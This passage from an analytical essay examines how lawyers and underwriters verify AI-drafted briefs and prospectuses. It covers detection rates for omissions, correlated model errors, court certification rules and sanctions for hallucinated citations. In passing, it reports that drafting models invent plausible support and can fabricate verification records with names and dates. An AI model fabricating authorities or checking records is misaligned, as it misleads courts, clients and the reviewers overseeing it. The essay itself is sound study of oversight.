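None of them detected omissions well enough to be useful without raising too many false alarms. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to compare with the transcript. Having the software first list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one, worked better. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

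The main tests used one family of GPT models with no extended reasoning, so these are not the best results AI could achieve. But a Gemini judge showed the same gap between detecting false statements and detecting omissions. The physicians in the simulation described earlier showed no such gap, although they missed most errors of both kinds.

This gap matters for a prospectus because Section 11 covers material omissions as well as false statements. A tool that compared each sentence of the BarChris prospectus with its source would not have detected the undisclosed officer loans.

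An underwriter could adapt the listing method by having software extract every loan, covenant, large customer and lawsuit from the company's files, then check whether the draft mentions each one. But a consultation contains a few dozen relevant facts, while a company's files contain thousands of facts, most of which do not belong in a prospectus. If the software reported 4,000 missing facts, somebody would still have to decide which were material. The software would also miss anything nobody wrote down, such as a phone call in which the largest customer told the chief executive that it planned to leave.

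### When two reviews use the same model

The company's lawyers and the underwriter's lawyers both review a prospectus. The second review adds protection only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose each firm uses software that catches 90% of errors. If the two programs' misses are unrelated, about 1% of errors get past both. If both firms use the same model in the same way, nearly 10% could get past both, almost as many as would get past one.

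Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, so as models improve, a second model may become less useful as a check on the first.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this overlap somewhat because they offer only a few wrong answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude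 models shared, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

Demir and Canbaz are more optimistic about combining models, because all seven models failed on only 8 of the 3,396 claims. But if the models' errors had been independent, the expected number, given their individual error rates, would have been far below one. At least three models failed on each of 290 claims, compared with about 50 if errors had been independent. This is partly because some claims are harder than others, but a second reviewer faces the same hard claims.

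A second model is still worth using. In Demir's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of the questions. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed cut this to 9.4%. In these remaining errors, both models chose the same wrong holding. The extra check also raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Law firms on the same deal should therefore tell each other which tools they used. Checking the draft with a different developer's model helps a little, but checking it against different evidence probably helps more. If the company's lawyers use a model to compare the draft with the contracts, the underwriter's lawyers can call customers and read the most important contracts themselves.

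### The case for counting a machine check

The best argument for letting a signer rely on software is that the alternative is often a tired person who checks too little. Software can apply the same instructions to the last citation as to the first. It is also cheap. The most expensive model in Demir's test cost 66 cents per 1,000 questions. Checking a real citation takes more work, but even at a hundred times that price it would cost about 7 cents, compared with $50 for the lawyer in the earlier example.

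Software may also catch more errors than a human reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of the wrong pages cited in Verma's briefs and wrongly flagged 11.9% of correct citations. At those rates, it would flag about five citations in the 40-citation brief, where each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong. If a lawyer opened those five and judged them correctly, the chance that the brief still contained a wrong citation would fall from 55% to about 13%. If a reviewer instead checked all 40 but found only a third of the errors, it would fall to 42%.

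If courts gave signers no credit for using such software, fewer signers would pay for it. One could even argue that failing to run such a cheap check is careless.

However, the calculation assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. Verma moved citations to other pages, whereas a drafting model tends to invent support that sounds right. Real briefs are also much longer than the test excerpts. Liu and colleagues' excerpts typically contained two citations, and GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. One brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations. Software is also not perfectly consistent. Fox and colleagues' software judges gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeated runs.

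Taranukhin and Shwartz object that automated judges fail in the same ways as the systems they evaluate, so an expert should confirm the judges' verdicts on high-risk claims. This objection is strong when software judges what a case supports, and weaker when it searches text. A computer can certify a mathematical proof because the rules for a correct proof are fully formal, but no such rules define a material omission.

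It seems right for courts to count a tested tool as part of a reasonable inquiry when it looks up whether a case exists or a quotation matches its source. They should also be sceptical of a signer who didn't run such an easy search. Software can help a lawyer decide what to read first when checking whether a draft misrepresents its authorities. If the software finds no omissions, that result should count for very little.

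### What the rules accept

Courts in New South Wales require lawyers to verify that the authorities in written submissions exist, are accurate and are relevant. Under the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, this verification "must not be carried out by using a Gen AI tool or program". The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *PN SC Gen 23 announcement* (2025) inserted the word "solely" into its own version of that paragraph. Under that wording, a lawyer can use generative AI for part of the check, but a person or another kind of tool must do the rest. The Local Court of New South Wales adopted the Supreme Court's rule in January 2026, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

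The rule restricts only generative AI, so it seems to let lawyers use an ordinary database search or text comparison. That limit is sensible because those tools are the most reliable for checking quotations.

US rules mostly don't specify how a draft must be checked. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry and does not mention software, so a judge could give a machine check some weight. Florida's rule requires accurate citations, so compliance depends on whether the citations are right, regardless of how they were checked. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and public comment closed in August 2026. The Tenth Circuit's new certificate is stricter because it requires verification by a person.

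*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision of the California Court of Appeal, suggests how courts may treat software under the more open rules. Demir cites it for the principle that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. On that view, a machine check can supplement the lawyer's reading but not replace it. The court also refused to order the lawyer who had filed fabricated citations to pay the other side, partly because the other side had not alerted the court to the fabrications. Verma suggests that lawyers may therefore need to check their opponents' citations too, and a quick automated search would be an inexpensive way to start.

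## Showing that the check was done

A signature doesn't show how long the signer spent checking a document. In testimony that became public in 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, said he had signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute during working hours. His affidavits looked like anyone else's, and his pace came to light only when a lawyer questioned him under oath.

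A court that wants to treat careful and careless signers differently therefore needs other evidence of what each signer did. So do directors and underwriters, who have to prove their own care under Section 11. Courts have mostly tried to get this evidence by requiring certificates about AI use.

### The Fifth Circuit's two boxes

Briefs in federal appeals already include a certificate that they keep to the length limit and use a permitted typeface. In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed adding a statement about AI use to that certificate. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* would have required lawyers and self-represented parties to tick one of two boxes. One stated that nobody had used generative AI to draft the document. The other stated that somebody had, and that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, "including all citations and legal analysis",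 and approved it. If the certificate contained a material misrepresentation, the court could have struck the document and sanctioned the signer.

The court received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practising lawyers. Elrod recounts that many of them argued that existing rules already require accurate filings. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reports that a federal judge in Texas was among the opponents.

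The Institute for Justice's *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) compares two lawyers. One asks ChatGPT to write a whole motion, while the other writes the motion and asks ChatGPT to make one section clearer. Both would tick the same box, so the second lawyer might give up a useful tool to avoid the judge's suspicion, or might falsely deny using it. The institute, a public-interest law firm, also points out that a lawyer can copy a sentence from a colleague's research memo without knowing that an AI wrote it. It suggests that any certificate should state only that a human has reviewed any AI-generated text, so that nobody has to reveal whether they used AI.

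In the Texas Lawbook, the appellate lawyer David Coale predicted side disputes about the certificates. He described a Tennessee case in which one party accused the other of misusing a word processor's double-spacing setting. Anyone can measure line spacing with a ruler, but to prove that a lawyer "used" AI, an opponent might rely on detection software, which Coale called notoriously inaccurate. He also thought that conventional databases made fake law easy to catch, as they had in *Mata*. That argument is weaker now, since many of the recent errors are false statements about real cases.

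The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule in 2024. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, called dropping the rule a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, because existing rules already require diligence and provide plenty of sanctions.

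In *Fletcher* (February 2026), Elrod repeated that the existing rules are "well equipped to handle these types of cases". The same opinion describes the problem of AI hallucination as "getting worse—not better". Both statements can be true if handling a case means punishing the lawyer afterwards. But the court had also concluded in 2024 that the existing rules were enough to deter misconduct, and the *Fletcher* opinion gives little support for that conclusion.

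The two boxes might not have deterred Heather Hersh either. After a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly, she swore there that her firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence and candour. About three months later she filed her brief in *Fletcher*, which had not been checked. With a certificate, even before they asked her anything, the judges would have had a specific false statement to punish, because on their findings either box would have been false.

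### Courts that went the other way

On the day of the *Fletcher* ruling, Oklahoma's highest criminal court adopted a rule on AI. That spring, two federal trial judges in the Middle District of Florida issued stricter orders, one in Jacksonville and one in Orlando. The Orlando order was filed in a single case.

| | Must the filer reveal AI use? | What the filer must certify |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit proposal | Yes | If they used AI, that a human reviewed and approved all generated text |
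| Oklahoma Rule 1.17 | No | Nothing |
| Jacksonville order, April 2 | Yes | If they used AI, that a human reviewed the text it drafted, and that all citations are real and accurately reflect their sources |
| Orlando order, May 27 | Yes, with a description of how they used it | If they used AI, that they personally read every case, under penalty of perjury |

The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) clearly requires "a person responsible for the document" to verify anything that AI produced or modified. It doesn't require anyone to file a certificate, so the court gets no new evidence that the verification was done. In a separate opinion, Presiding Judge Lumpkin wrote that a lawyer's signature already certifies that every citation and quotation is correct.

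The Jacksonville order, the Middle District of Florida's *In re Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers AI-drafted language even if a human later edited it, and it lets the filer rely on another person's review. The Orlando order, the same court's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not allow that, and it requires the filer to copy one of two certificates word for word. Oddly, filers who used AI must swear that they read every case, while those who did not use it must state only that they understand they have an obligation to do so.

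The person who signs a filing may not know where all of its text came from. In the District of Colorado, one judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* is meant to solve this by requiring a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. The colleague who wrote the research memo may then have to sign too, and is much more likely to know where the memo's sentences came from.

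The Fifth Circuit's decision didn't stop trial courts in its region from making rules. The Eastern District of Texas at first required only self-represented litigants to verify AI content. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, an October 2025 order extended that duty to everyone after the court saw more and more filings that nobody had reviewed properly. In a survey of such orders, Yeary (2026) reports that the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of a brief.

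The Tenth Circuit proposed its certificate in September 2026 and published the final rules on November 20. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already have to check their filings but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that they had not checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters. The proposal covered legal analysis as well as citations and quotations. In describing the final version, Henderson mentions only authorities and quotations, so the court may have dropped legal analysis.

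From January 15, 2026, filers in state court in Miami-Dade County, Florida, had to disclose any use of generative AI on the face of the document. Judge Benjamin, in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, presented that order as a way to reinforce lawyers' existing duties. On May 28 the Florida Supreme Court overrode such local orders when it adopted its statewide accuracy rule, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) explains. That decision did not bind the federal judges in Jacksonville and Orlando.

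### What a certificate adds

The strongest argument for a certificate is that it reaches people at the right moment. Self-represented litigants may never have heard of Rule 11, and the Orlando certificate makes them state that they have read the rule. A lawyer who would sign an unchecked brief may hesitate to swear that they have read every case. The Orlando judge pointed out that an AI-drafted filing costs little to produce, while the court spends public money finding out that a case does not exist. A certificate shifts a little of that burden back to the filer.

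Disclosure is also meant to show the judge and the opponent which filings need a closer look, but this works only while AI use is unusual. In the survey mentioned earlier, 96% of summer associates used AI at work. The Orlando order exempts "traditional" use of Westlaw, LexisNexis and search engines, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Because the order also tells filers to disclose whenever they are in doubt, a cautious lawyer will disclose almost every time. Those who don't disclose will include some who used no AI and some who are hiding it, and the judge cannot tell them apart.

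Certificates also give the parties more to argue about. Yeary, who writes for lawyers defending drug and device companies, calls certificates "litigation tools" and advises readers to study their opponents' certificates for grounds to seek sanctions. That could expose some bad filings, but it could also lead to disputes about whether a grammar tool counts as AI, which don't help anyone decide whether a quotation is real.

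No study appears to have compared error rates in courts with and without certificates. Judging by the arguments alone, the useful part of a certificate is the statement that a named person opened every source. The statement about AI use is harder to define, invites disputes and gives the reader less information. It would be simpler to require the statement about sources from everyone, whatever tools they used.

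### What a useful record holds

Even a specific certificate is only the signer's word that the document was checked. John Cronan, a federal judge in New York, goes further and requires litigants who used AI to describe in detail how they verified its output, according to Yeary. Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in California, requires parties to keep records of their prompts and the AI-drafted passages. Prompts can show how a draft was produced, but they aren't evidence that anyone checked it.

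A record of the check itself should connect each statement to the source that someone opened. This is how part of one might look for the company in the earlier example, whose AI-drafted prospectus miscounted its largest customer:

| Statement in the draft | Source opened | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customer exceeds 15% of revenue | Sales ledger; ownership records of the 20 largest accounts | Analyst, March 3 | Wrong: three accounts belong to one group. Changed to 40% |
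| The bank loan falls due in 2029 | Loan agreement, page 14 | Junior lawyer, March 4 | Correct |
| The market will grow by 12% a year | None: nobody could find the study | Junior lawyer, March 4 | Not checked. Deleted on March 6 |

People are most tempted to leave out rows like the last one. A signer needs to know which statements nobody has checked so they can remove them, investigate them or decide to accept them before signing. The record should also identify the version of the draft that was checked, since a later rewrite can make every row out of date.

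Keeping such a record doesn't cost much. If each entry takes a minute and the checker's time costs $300 an hour, the record costs $200 for a brief with 40 citations. For a prospectus with 3,000 checkable statements, it costs $15,000, less than 0.01% of a $200 million offering.

Underwriters have long kept similar records. Their lawyers ask the company for a document supporting each factual claim, known as "back-up", and usually number these documents to match a marked copy of the prospectus. The auditors often attach marked pages to their comfort letter, with a symbol beside each circled figure to show what they compared it with. SEC staff can also ask the company to support its claims.

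These back-up files help because reviewers may forget what they checked. A Section 11 suit may come years after the review, and the junior lawyer in the BarChris case could later remember seeing only one major contract. But the company picks the documents, so it can support a claim about market growth with the most flattering study available. The file also starts from the sentences in the draft, so it has no entry for a covenant that the draft leaves out. Adding a list of the loans, contracts and lawsuits that the reviewers looked for would partly fix this.

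### Faked records and routine ticks

A model can fill in the table above in seconds, including the names and dates. Even people who start out completing it honestly tend to end up just ticking boxes after a few hundred times. Automatic logs are harder to fake than forms, but they show only that somebody opened a page. Still, if a log shows forty court decisions opened in twenty minutes, a supervisor can be fairly sure that nobody read them.

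It helps to ask for entries that another person can test easily. The Sixth Circuit's demand for copies of each case with the quoted words highlighted is a good model, unlike a tick beside the word "verified", which cannot be tested. Even if software produces the copies, a judge can open any one and see within a minute whether the words are there.

A supervisor can also look at how often the checker finds errors. Suppose that 2% of the citations in a firm's drafts are wrong, independently of one another. A thorough checker would then have only a 1.8% chance of finding no errors in five 40-citation briefs, so a report of no errors would be a reason to test the checker. If the errors instead cluster in one brief out of ten, a thorough checker would have a 59% chance of finding none in five briefs, and the same report would be little reason for suspicion. It would take 29 clean briefs in a row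 for the chance to fall below 5%.

Some regulators now put the burden of proof on the organisation that claims a human was involved. Colorado's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, presume that an AI's score influenced a hiring decision if the employer saw it before deciding. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that an employer who disputes this needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree. The same questions are worth asking about a signer. The *Fletcher* judges in effect put the same burden on Hersh without any such rule.

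### Who gets to see the file

Lawyers reasonably worry that their opponent will obtain a detailed record. Prompts can contain a client's private facts or reveal which arguments the lawyer thinks are weak. Federal rules generally protect material that a party prepares for litigation, and a log of citation checks would normally qualify, so an opponent could not ordinarily demand it. The protection is weaker once a judge has grounds to suspect a filing, as the lawyers in *Whiting* learned when they refused to answer the Sixth Circuit's questions.

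This is a reason for the firm to keep the record rather than file it. The judge can ask for it if something looks wrong, and otherwise the client's confidences stay in the firm. A court order requiring every filer to describe their AI use on the public docket reveals more confidential information and, for most filings, is less useful.

An underwriter's file probably has less protection, because the bank creates it to do a deal and not to fight a lawsuit. The bank will also want to show the file to a court to prove its due diligence defence, and it generally cannot produce the helpful pages and withhold the rest. Writing less down, particularly about what nobody checked, seems unwise, though some advisers may conclude that it is safer. A row marked "not checked" is damaging mainly if the statement was important and stayed in the prospectus anyway, and in that case the bank had no good defence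 even without the row. If the bank has no record, it has to prove from memory that its investigation was reasonable.

### Staged review

A different approach is to reduce human checking as the AI builds up a track record. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, using a short list of topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

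If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, and would have recognised any, the AI's error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 it is below 0.6%. That is more evidence than most law firms have about their drafting tools, and 500 is also more than the 352 clean drafts calculated earlier for one set of costs. But if the physician catches only a third of the errors, like the physicians in the simulation of AI-drafted messages, these limits rise to about 9% and 1.8%.

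Weekly sampling is a good way to detect that a system has got worse, but it gives any particular patient little protection. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20, and a software update makes 5% of them wrong. A physician who recognises every error has a 64% chance of seeing at least one in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. After two weeks, about 20 patients have received a wrong prescription, and the physician has checked about two of those prescriptions.

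Checking only a sample of documents could not satisfy a duty that applies to each one. Rule 11 applies to every paper a lawyer presents, and the Tenth Circuit's certificate will cover every cited authority. A lawyer who checked one brief in ten could not truthfully sign the certificate for the other nine. Reviewing documents only after filing would also fall short. A lawyer could withdraw a bad brief early, but the opponent may already have paid someone to answer it. For a prospectus, later review would be too late, because liability under Section 11 depends on the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, and investors may have bought the shares that day.

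The prescribing scheme avoids this conflict because, after the early stages, nobody promises to check each prescription. Patients rely on the state's approval of the process rather than a physician's approval of their own prescription. The scheme also suits the task because there are few choices, the cases are similar, and patients can usually tell if the treatment is making things worse. Briefs and prospectuses vary much more, and their readers may not discover an error for years.

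Sampling is easier to defend inside a single document. Auditors sign reports on accounts without examining every transaction, and the standard US report states that they examined evidence "on a test basis". An underwriter could check every important statement in a prospectus and sample the minor ones, as long as it records which statements it treated each way. Law firms could have one person check every citation and another recheck a few filings each week. The second person could go back to rechecking every filing whenever the drafting model changes.

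## Setting the penalty when an error gets through

A good record helps a judge distinguish a signer who missed one quotation from one who never opened the sources. The judge must then decide what penalty to impose, if any. Federal judges have several powers to punish an unchecked filing, and the power they use affects how much fault they must find and whether the opponent gets any money.

### The powers and the fault each requires

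| Power | Fault the judge must find | What the judge can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the opponent's motion | An unreasonable inquiry | Training or other non-monetary steps, a penalty paid to the court, the opponent's legal fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | In most circuits, an unreasonable inquiry; in some, conduct close to contempt, or bad faith | The same, except the opponent's fees |
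| Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38 | A frivolous appeal, whether or not the lawyer meant it to be | The opponent's losses, including fees, and up to double costs |
| Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46 | Conduct unbecoming a lawyer, or breach of a court rule | Discipline, up to disbarment from that court |
| 28 U.S.C. 1927 | Prolonging a case "unreasonably and vexatiously" | The extra costs and fees this caused |
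| Inherent power | Bad faith, or something close to it | Fines, fees, contempt, disqualification, loss of the case |
| Referral for discipline | None, because the disciplinary body decides for itself | Nothing directly, though the body can reprimand, suspend or disbar |

Rule 11(c) gives a filer 21 days, called the safe harbour, to withdraw or correct a paper before an opponent can file a motion for sanctions. The safe harbour does not apply when a judge acts without a motion, but the judge must first order the filer to explain. Either way, the sanction must be "limited to what suffices to deter repetition" by the filer or by others in a similar position, so its purpose is not to repay the harm. A judge also cannot fine a client for a lawyer's legal arguments.

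The level of fault required can decide whether a lawyer is sanctioned. Rodriguez describes *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a lawyer filed three invented cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had supplied. The lawyer wrongly believed that a respected colleague had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness at most and imposed no sanction, because the Second Circuit requires bad faith when a judge raises the matter. Most other circuits would have let the judge punish the same conduct. The circuits also disagree about section 1927, with the Sixth requiring more than negligence but less than bad faith and the Second requiring bad faith. Rule 38 is less demanding. In Amarsingh's case, the Tenth Circuit judged her conduct objectively, without asking whether she had acted in bad faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*.

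In practice, sanctions under a court's inherent power do not always require much more fault than sanctions under Rule 11, although the standard sounds stricter. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, Renfer's legal arguments were valid but his quotations were not, so the judge thought Rule 11 was a poor fit and used inherent power instead. When Renfer said he had meant to check the draft, the judge answered that Renfer had deliberately used AI and deliberately had the brief filed, and that invented authority was a foreseeable result. By that reasoning, almost anyone who files an unchecked AI draft does so knowingly, which brings the test close to negligence. But the judge also relied on Renfer's evasiveness, so the case does not settle what would happen to a lawyer who admitted everything at once.

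### The sanctions in Whiting

One of the heaviest penalties so far came from Judge Bush (2026) on March 13, 2026, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, which involved three appeals from a dispute over a town's fireworks show. The Sixth Circuit counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs by Van Irion and Russ Egli, excluding anything that might have been a typing error.

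Some of the cited cases were real, and some of the legal points were sound. Bush held that an appeal can be frivolous because of how a lawyer argues it, even if better arguments were available. A lawyer who invents law therefore cannot escape Rule 38 by showing that an honest brief would have had a chance. Because Rule 38 covers only costs and losses, the court used its inherent power for the fines. It ordered that:

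- Irion and Egli together pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for all three appeals.
- They together pay double the other side's costs.
- Each of them pays the court $15,000, which covers all three appeals.
- The chief judge consider disciplinary proceedings.

Other accounts give different totals. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026) puts the fine at $45,000 a lawyer, apparently by counting $15,000 for each appeal. The opinion left the amount of the fee award to be decided later. Dinsmore & Shohl reports $26,315, while UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than $30,000.

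Bush chose $15,000 because the misconduct ran through three cases and smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate" to stop other lawyers. He also listed four aggravating factors. The lawyers were already appealing sanctions orders when they filed these briefs. Both had a record of dishonesty towards courts, and a federal trial court had suspended Irion for five years during the briefing. They refused to answer the court's questions, and they accused the judges of conspiring to harass them instead of apologising, as most lawyers in their position do. The court did not punish their client because it had no evidence that he took part.

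### From a lost case to a warning

The client in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* fared worse. Judge Failla recounts that two days after the client's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed false citations, another defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, emailed him a list of them. Feldman asked MacMull to check the replacement brief and falsely told him that he had already informed the court. When Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman contrasted himself with the lawyers in *Mata*, using a quotation that does not appear in *Mata* but came from an article on a law firm's website. His next brief also cited a fake case.

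In February 2026 Failla struck the client's papers and entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), the client's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. It is odd for a client to lose this way under a rule that protects clients from fines for their lawyers' legal arguments. Removing Feldman from the case would have put more of the penalty on the person responsible, though it would also have made the plaintiffs wait. A New York judge, apparently Failla, later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

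In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a Delaware patent case, Judge Choe-Groves describes a lawyer who used an AI tool to draft a brief on the meaning of certain terms in a patent. He jumped between sections while editing and missed a page that proposed the wrong meaning for his own client. When he noticed, he told his opponents, who had already spent time answering the mistaken arguments, and the two sides then told the court. In August 2026 Choe-Groves gave only a warning and declined to impose sanctions, because the lawyer had disclosed the errors quickly and had not been evasive.

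That brief contained no fake cases, which made leniency easier. A California employment case is closer to *Flycatcher*. In it, a magistrate judge refused to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly hallucinated citation because the lawyer had promptly corrected the brief and said her firm had acted to prevent a repeat (Mealey's, *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026)).

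Many penalties lie between these extremes. UIC Law Library describes the first two below. The others appear in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

| Court, 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Oregon, March | Claims dismissed for good, a $15,500 sanction, and more than $94,000 in fees split between two sets of lawyers |
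| Northern Alabama, March | Three-month suspension from that court, removal from the case, and more than $47,000 in fees |
| Kansas, February | $5,000 and loss of admission to the court for the lawyer who took responsibility; $3,000 each for two others |
| Maine, May | A training course and new checking procedures at the lawyer's firm |

Candour and repetition seem to affect the penalty more than the number of errors does. Feldman's first brief had about 21 false citations and quotations, not many fewer than the *Whiting* briefs, but a quick and full admission might well have saved his client's case. Harm affects the penalty mostly through fee awards, which grow with the time an opponent wastes. Judges also give credit for new safeguards and, as in Kansas, consider each lawyer's role. Renfer got only a public reprimand, although he had called his errors "clerical" and did not mention AI until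 the judge questioned him under oath. The judge wrote that serious sanctions would ordinarily have been justified, but that Renfer had already suffered professionally. News reports said the Justice Department had fired him.

The effects of candour and repetition on the penalty are hard to separate, because a lawyer who promptly admits the first error has less opportunity to repeat it. A handful of cases therefore can't show how much candour alone reduces the penalty.

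### Whether sanctions deter

Rodriguez tabulates 50 federal matters from June 2023 to November 2025 in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers over hallucinated material. Judges imposed such sanctions in 43. Individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. In the 31 cases with a fine, the median total was $2,000. Eight cases had fee awards of a known amount, from $1,485 to $85,568. The sample leaves out cases where the judge only gave a warning, so it overstates how often judges punish.

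He argues that these sanctions have failed to deter, based in part on the rising number of cases. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. But the number of cases depends on how many filings lawyers and litigants draft with AI, how many of those contain errors, and how many of the errors somebody notices. Suppose that in one year people file 10,000 AI-drafted papers, 10% contain false authority, and courts notice a fifth of those. That makes 200 cases. If people file 30,000 such papers the next year, 5% contain false authority, and courts notice two-fifths of those, there will be 600 cases, three times as many, even though the share of papers with false authority has halved.

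Both of the other quantities have probably risen. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. Opponents have also had more reason to look for fake citations since *Noland*, in which the court denied fees to a party that had not reported the other side's. ABA Journal quotes April Dawson as saying that courts have since used stronger language towards lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications. The recent fall in Charlotin's worldwide count likewise does not show that sanctions work, since better models could explain it. A proper test would compare random samples of filings from before and after a court raised its penalties, but nobody appears to have done one.

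Repeat offenders like Feldman show that warnings do not stop everyone, but lawyers who became careful after one fine never appear in the data again. *Fivehouse* offers a small piece of evidence that warnings can have an effect. The judge ordered Renfer and his office to explain why they should not face sanctions. Before any judge had imposed a penalty, the head of the office told all his lawyers to verify every quotation personally and to take two ethics courses within the month. Embarrassing an employer may therefore achieve more than fining an individual.

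### When the penalty is smaller than the harm

The earlier formula for checking time shows why small fines might be too weak. In its example, an error that got through took up 600 minutes, and checking was worthwhile when the chance of error was above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

Those 600 minutes include time that the opponent and the court lose. A selfish signer would count only the penalty they expect to pay. If an error that gets through brings a 20% chance of a $5,000 penalty, the amount in *Mata*, the penalty is worth 1,000 minutes at $300 an hour. The expected penalty is then 200 minutes, and the threshold rises to 5/(200 − 10), or 2.6%. The median fine of $2,000 is worth 400 minutes.

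| What the signer counts | Expected cost | Threshold | Time spent on a draft with a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 600 minutes | 0.85% | 12.3 minutes |
| A 20% chance of a $5,000 penalty | 200 minutes | 2.6% | 6.7 minutes |
| A 20% chance of a $2,000 penalty | 80 minutes | 7.1% | 1.7 minutes |

In the second row, errors escape about three times as often as they should. If the draft had only a 2% chance of containing an error, that signer would not check it at all, although the harm would justify 4.3 minutes of checking. To make the signer count all the harm, courts would have to either penalise 60% of escaped errors or raise the penalty to 3,000 minutes, equivalent to the $15,000 that each lawyer paid in *Whiting*.

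A smaller change may be enough if judges excuse signers who checked properly. In the second row, the signer's total would be about 13.3 minutes, including repairs, for the full 12.3-minute check with no penalty, compared with about 12.7 for a 6.7-minute check that risks the penalty. Raising the chance of a penalty from 20% to 25% would give the full check the lower total. But this works only if judges can tell who did the full check, which is another reason to keep records.

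The example probably understates what signers have to lose. Renfer had worked at his office for 17 years, and a lawyer who appears in the news for citing fake cases may lose clients as well as a few thousand dollars. However, these losses will not much influence a signer who thinks the chance of discovery is 2%.

Section 11 comes closer to charging for the harm, because investors can claim their losses. In the earlier example of the miscounted customer, the company owed $60 million, and no rule limited that sum to the amount needed for deterrence. Investors do not always sue, and underwriters and auditors seldom pay, so the deterrent is weaker than the statute alone would make it. Even so, a company that checks a prospectus carelessly risks paying for most of the damage, while a lawyer who checks a brief carelessly usually risks paying for a small part of it.

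### Four proposals for Rule 11

Rodriguez proposes four changes, meant to make penalties more certain, quicker and heavier.

The first is official guidance on what counts as a reasonable inquiry into an AI draft. Lawyers would have to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, and review the arguments for logic and merit. They could not delegate this duty to software or to another person. Judges already require most of this. The ban on delegation changes little if it means only that the signer remains responsible, but it could do harm if it stopped firms from using trained cite-checkers, who may well catch more errors than the busy partner who signs.

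He would also apply the same objective test no matter who raises the problem. This would matter in practice, because judges raised it themselves in all 50 of his cases. The Second Circuit defends its bad-faith test by arguing that a lawyer facing a judge's order has not had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and might avoid legitimate but unusual arguments for fear of punishment. That worry is reasonable for novel arguments, but not for whether a case exists. The rulemakers could limit the objective test to whether cited authorities exist and are quoted accurately.

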